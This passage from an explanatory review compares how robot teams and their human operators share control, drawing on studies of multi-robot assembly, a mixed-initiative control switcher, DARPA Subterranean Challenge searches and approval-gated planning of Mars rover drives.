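- **Mixed-initiative.** The robots could call for help, and the operator also watched throughout and could take over at any time.
- **Teleoperation.** The operator controlled all the robots by hand, using a camera view and a diagram. This is manual control.

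In the two middle modes, the operator could take over part of a task. Most tasks had an action and a check on whether the action had worked, and the operator could do either. When a beam was nearly in place, the remaining gap was about the size of the error in the Roving Eye's measurements, so the operator could often judge better whether the beam was in. When the Roving Eye lost sight of one of the bar codes it used to identify objects, the operator had a better idea of where to point the camera, but the software was better at detecting the bar code.

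### Asking whenever a person would be quicker

The robots decided whether to ask by comparing two expected times, one with the robot making the next attempt and one with the operator making it. For the robot, the expected time is

s × time to succeed + (1 − s) × (time to fail + expected time from then on)

Here, s is the robot's chance of success, given how often it has already failed at this task. The last term assumes that whoever is expected to be quicker makes the next attempt.

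Suppose a robot has an 80% chance of inserting a beam on its first attempt. A successful attempt takes 60 seconds and a failed one takes 120, while the operator always succeeds in 100 seconds. If the robot tries first and the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + 100) = 92 seconds. This is less than the operator's 100 seconds, so the robot should try. If it fails and its chance drops to 40%, a second attempt has an expected time of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 220 = 156 seconds, so it should ask the operator for help.

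The system kept separate records for each operator. It used a learning curve to predict how long a beginner's next attempt would take, then switched to the operator's average time after 15 to 20 attempts. If an operator took unusually long, the system asked for control back, because people rarely gave it up voluntarily.

This method does not count the operator's effort. If the operator in the example needed 85 seconds instead of 100, the robot would hand over the job at once to save about four seconds. Sellner and colleagues acknowledged that a skilled operator could end up answering calls almost continuously. The system also did not account for how busy the operator was, so it could ask one person for help with several tasks at once. Sellner and colleagues suggested adding the operator's queue to the expected time, and considered replacing time with a full cost model.

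### Faster than a person, more reliable than robots alone

Two operators completed 96 trials between them, and the robots did another 24 alone. Each trial covered one side of the square. The times exclude failed trials.

| Mode | Successful trials | Average time per side | Operator's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 75% | 7.3 minutes | None |
| System-initiative | Generally higher than full autonomy | At most 8.2 minutes | About half that of teleoperation, but one operator found it frustrating |
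| Mixed-initiative | Higher than system-initiative | At most 8.2 minutes | About half that of teleoperation |
| Teleoperation | 96% | 12.2 to 15.2 minutes | Highest |

The difference in reliability matters more for a whole structure than for one side. If failures are independent, robots that succeed on 75% of sides will finish all four 32% of the time, compared with 85% for an operator who succeeds on 96%. A companion paper, *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (Heger and Singh, 2006), also reports that the combined team came close to the speed of full autonomy and the reliability of teleoperation.

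One operator's success rate in system-initiative mode was no better than that of the robots alone. A robot can ask for help only with failures it detects, so if it misses most failures, an operator who is not watching adds little. In mixed-initiative mode, where operators did watch, one operator was slightly slower, perhaps because they took over tasks that the robots would have finished sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

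These results apply to experts. Both operators were project members, because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training.

Operators who have been doing something else also need time to understand the problem. In a separate experiment, Sellner and colleagues had 32 people play a video game, then diagnose a failed attempt to insert a beam. They answered fastest after a replay of 5 to 10 seconds, even though they had to watch all of it before answering. They were most accurate with a 20-second replay. Extra camera views also improved accuracy but slowed them down. A short replay therefore seems worthwhile even when time is tight, but a wrong diagnosis could easily waste more time than a longer replay would take.

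### Changing control when progress slows

Disaster sites are harder to prepare for than a laboratory. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, plant workers with little training wore protective suits while driving robots for hours. The robots had some autonomous abilities, but the workers used manual control, partly because the industry did not trust those abilities. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes these conditions and proposes a controller that could help an overloaded operator.

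Their controller, which they call an expert-guided mixed-initiative control switcher, moves a robot between manual control and autonomous navigation. The "expert" is a route planner with a map of the building but no information about unexpected obstacles or faulty sensor readings. It works out how fast the robot would be moving towards its goal if nothing went wrong. The switcher compares this with the robot's actual speed and keeps a running average of the shortfall:

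new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × old average

The average prevents a brief pause from triggering a change. The shortfall is at most 0.1 metres per second, because the planner can only ask for a speed that the robot can reach almost immediately. If the robot stops completely, the average passes 0.07, the limit in an early version, after 20 updates. Chiou and colleagues chose these numbers because they best reproduced when people had changed levels in an earlier experiment.

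The early version changed autonomy levels far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which treats "large" as a matter of degree. It also doesn't change levels while the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably trying to get out of trouble.

If the robot is making poor progress, the switcher transfers control from the person to the navigation software, or from the software to the person. Unlike the assembly system, it does not estimate whether the other would do better. This works well if an operator has stopped driving to answer a radio call, but badly if neither the operator nor the software could get the robot past a blocked door.

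### When robot and operator fight for control

Chiou and colleagues first tested the switcher with 16 people who drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. At some points artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors, and at others the driver had to compare pictures of rotated objects. In a second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search part of a university building for hazard signs and "victims". A toy meerkat represented a living person and a teddy bear represented a dead one. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser sensor and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

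| Experiment | Who could change the level | Average time | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Changes of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator only | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Switcher only | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Both | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 (1.3 by the switcher) |
| Real robot | Nobody (manual control) | 366 s | 38.9 | – |
| Real robot | Operator only | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
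| Real robot | Both | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1 (3.4 by the switcher) |

Practice may explain much of the improvement with the switcher in simulation, because participants had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier. When both the operator and the switcher could change the level, the switcher made only about one change in ten, and for four people it made none. It may still have helped by reassuring participants. Most said they trusted it to keep the robot going if they neglected the robot, which could explain the lower workload.

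With the real robot, people did better when they could change the level themselves than when they had to steer all the time. Adding the switcher brought no measurable benefit, as the average time with it fell between the other two averages and did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this to conflicts over control. An operator might drive up to a hazard sign to read it while the switcher's goal was still the middle of the room. The switcher would detect a lack of progress and give control to the navigation software, and the operator would take it back. Operators made about 2.6 more changes of their own per trial with the switcher active than without it, which would be consistent with their reversing most of the 3.4 changes it made. The switcher paused for a couple of seconds after each change, but the conflicts lasted longer than that.

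Trials in which the switcher intervened more also took longer. The interventions may have slowed operators down, or the switcher may have intervened more often because they were already struggling. The switcher also could not detect that the operator had changed the goal. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting what the operator is trying to do, explaining each change, and letting either the operator or the switcher refuse one. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could then keep control without competing with the switcher for it.

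### Twelve missions with and without an operator

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied a robot team from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams of robots had to search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. The Australian-led team they studied tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-breaker.

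The study covers 16 missions, but only 12 compare the robots with and without an operator. The other four were earlier one-hour runs in caves, where operators steered the robots by hand less than 4% of the time. This suggested that the robots might manage alone, so the researchers tested this directly on an outdoor course in Brisbane.

Two operators, each with about 100 previous runs, worked with three or four robots in half-hour missions. Some robots ran on tracks and others were four-legged Spots. Each course had 16 objects, and the team scored a point for identifying one and locating it to within five metres. The operator could direct or steer the robots in half the missions, but could only confirm what the robots found in the rest.

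| Course and operator | Found with the operator directing | Found with the robots working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects the operator confirmed just after time ran out. The robots also covered 11% more ground when an operator directed them.

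Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on course 2, without which the totals are 76 and 72. An obstacle there left only a narrow gap. One robot got through alone but then stopped exploring, and another caught on temporary fencing and had to stop for the last seven minutes. The operator thought that steering the first robot a little further past the gap, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough to restart the search. People therefore helped most when a small intervention opened up a large area that the robots would otherwise have missed.

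Operators steered the robots by joystick for an average of only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the mission time, the robots worked in "directed autonomy", in which the operator assigns tasks or marks areas to search first and the robots work out how to proceed. One operator explained that a person who is steering can't pay attention to anything else.

### Where the operators did harm

Directing the robots took operators' attention away from what the robots found. When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a newly detected object and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. When they could not, the delays were 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds. The total difference of 1 minute 45 seconds could matter to a real survivor. But practice may explain part of it, because every operator did the directed mission first and then saw the course again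 with the robots working alone.

In an earlier cave run, operators also rolled some robots over after taking control because they didn't trust the robots' navigation. One operator admitted wanting to intervene more when in a bad mood. In the last pair of missions, the unaided robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the directed ones.

After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One recommended that new operators start by watching an autonomous run. This could prevent some unnecessary takeovers, although watching robots on a course that suits them might also teach people to trust them too much. Jiang and colleagues later tested learned alerts on a Spot robot, which address the opposite problem of operators not noticing when a robot needs help.

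Robots had two safety-related incidents with an operator directing them and three without, a difference too small to show which was safer. Even "full autonomy" in this study depended on several people, because a safety observer with a stop button followed every robot and the researchers had placed the communication relays in advance. A collapsed building would have no such observers and, in most cases, worse communications.

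### A question that takes a day to answer

An operator on Earth can't steer a Mars rover by joystick, because signals take up to 40 minutes to travel there and back. At that delay, 20 corrections made one at a time would take more than 13 hours. The wait is often longer in practice because rovers rely on scheduled contacts, and engineers typically send a rover one set of instructions for a whole Martian day.

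The ask-or-act threshold shows why this rules out most questions but not all. Suppose a rover loses a day of driving each time it asks, and the engineers' answer is always right. If taking the wrong way round a rock would delay it by an hour, the rover should never ask, even if it is certain to choose wrongly. If a patch of sand could trap it for good and it has 1,000 days of work left, it should stop and ask whenever the chance of getting stuck is above 0.1%.

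NASA divides the driving of its Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, in a similar way. Engineers on Earth choose the destination, set waypoints and mark areas to avoid. As the rover drives, its navigation software takes pictures, maps the ground ahead and picks a path around rocks. By the end of 2025, Perseverance had used this software to steer itself for roughly 90% of its total distance, though people still decided where it should go.

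In December 2025, NASA also tried automating some of the planning done on Earth. Anthropic's AI model Claude used images and terrain data from orbit to choose waypoints for two drives, each just over 200 metres long. Engineers reviewed the plans and checked the commands in a simulation before sending them to the rover.

This was approval-gated action, but the approval covered a whole drive instead of a single manoeuvre. Unlike the operator in Basich and colleagues' 2022 model, the engineers could not override the drive after approving it, because they could see a problem only after the rover had been dealing with it alone for at least several minutes. Their review and the rover's own hazard avoidance therefore had to catch any mistakes.

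Approval suits this job well. The engineers are on Earth with the planning software, so they can review a route without any signal delay and draw another if they refuse it. Two successful drives show that the process can work, but they are too few to show how often the model's plans need correcting. A planner whose routes failed one time in three would still have a 44% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

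### Getting help before it is urgent

The three settings differ in what help costs, how long a robot can wait for it and what a mistake would do:

| Setting | Price of help | Time available | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly in the laboratory | An operator's effort, plus time to catch up with the scene | The robots can usually pause | A failed side that the team must rebuild |
| Underground search | Attention taken from other robots and from possible survivors | 30 to 60 minutes for the whole mission | A missed survivor or a lost robot |
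| Driving on Mars | Up to a day of driving | The rover can usually stop and wait safely | Anything from a short delay to the end of the mission |

Serious consequences from errors are a reason to involve people, but the best time to involve them depends on the factors in the other two columns. In the laboratory, a robot could try a task and call for help after it failed, because a failed attempt usually wasted only a few minutes. A Mars rover that has driven into deep sand may be impossible to free, so engineers do most of their work before it sets off. Although the search operators had a joystick, they worked more like the rover engineers. By marking promising areas early, they could guide several robots at once, whereas freeing a single stuck robot took all their attention.
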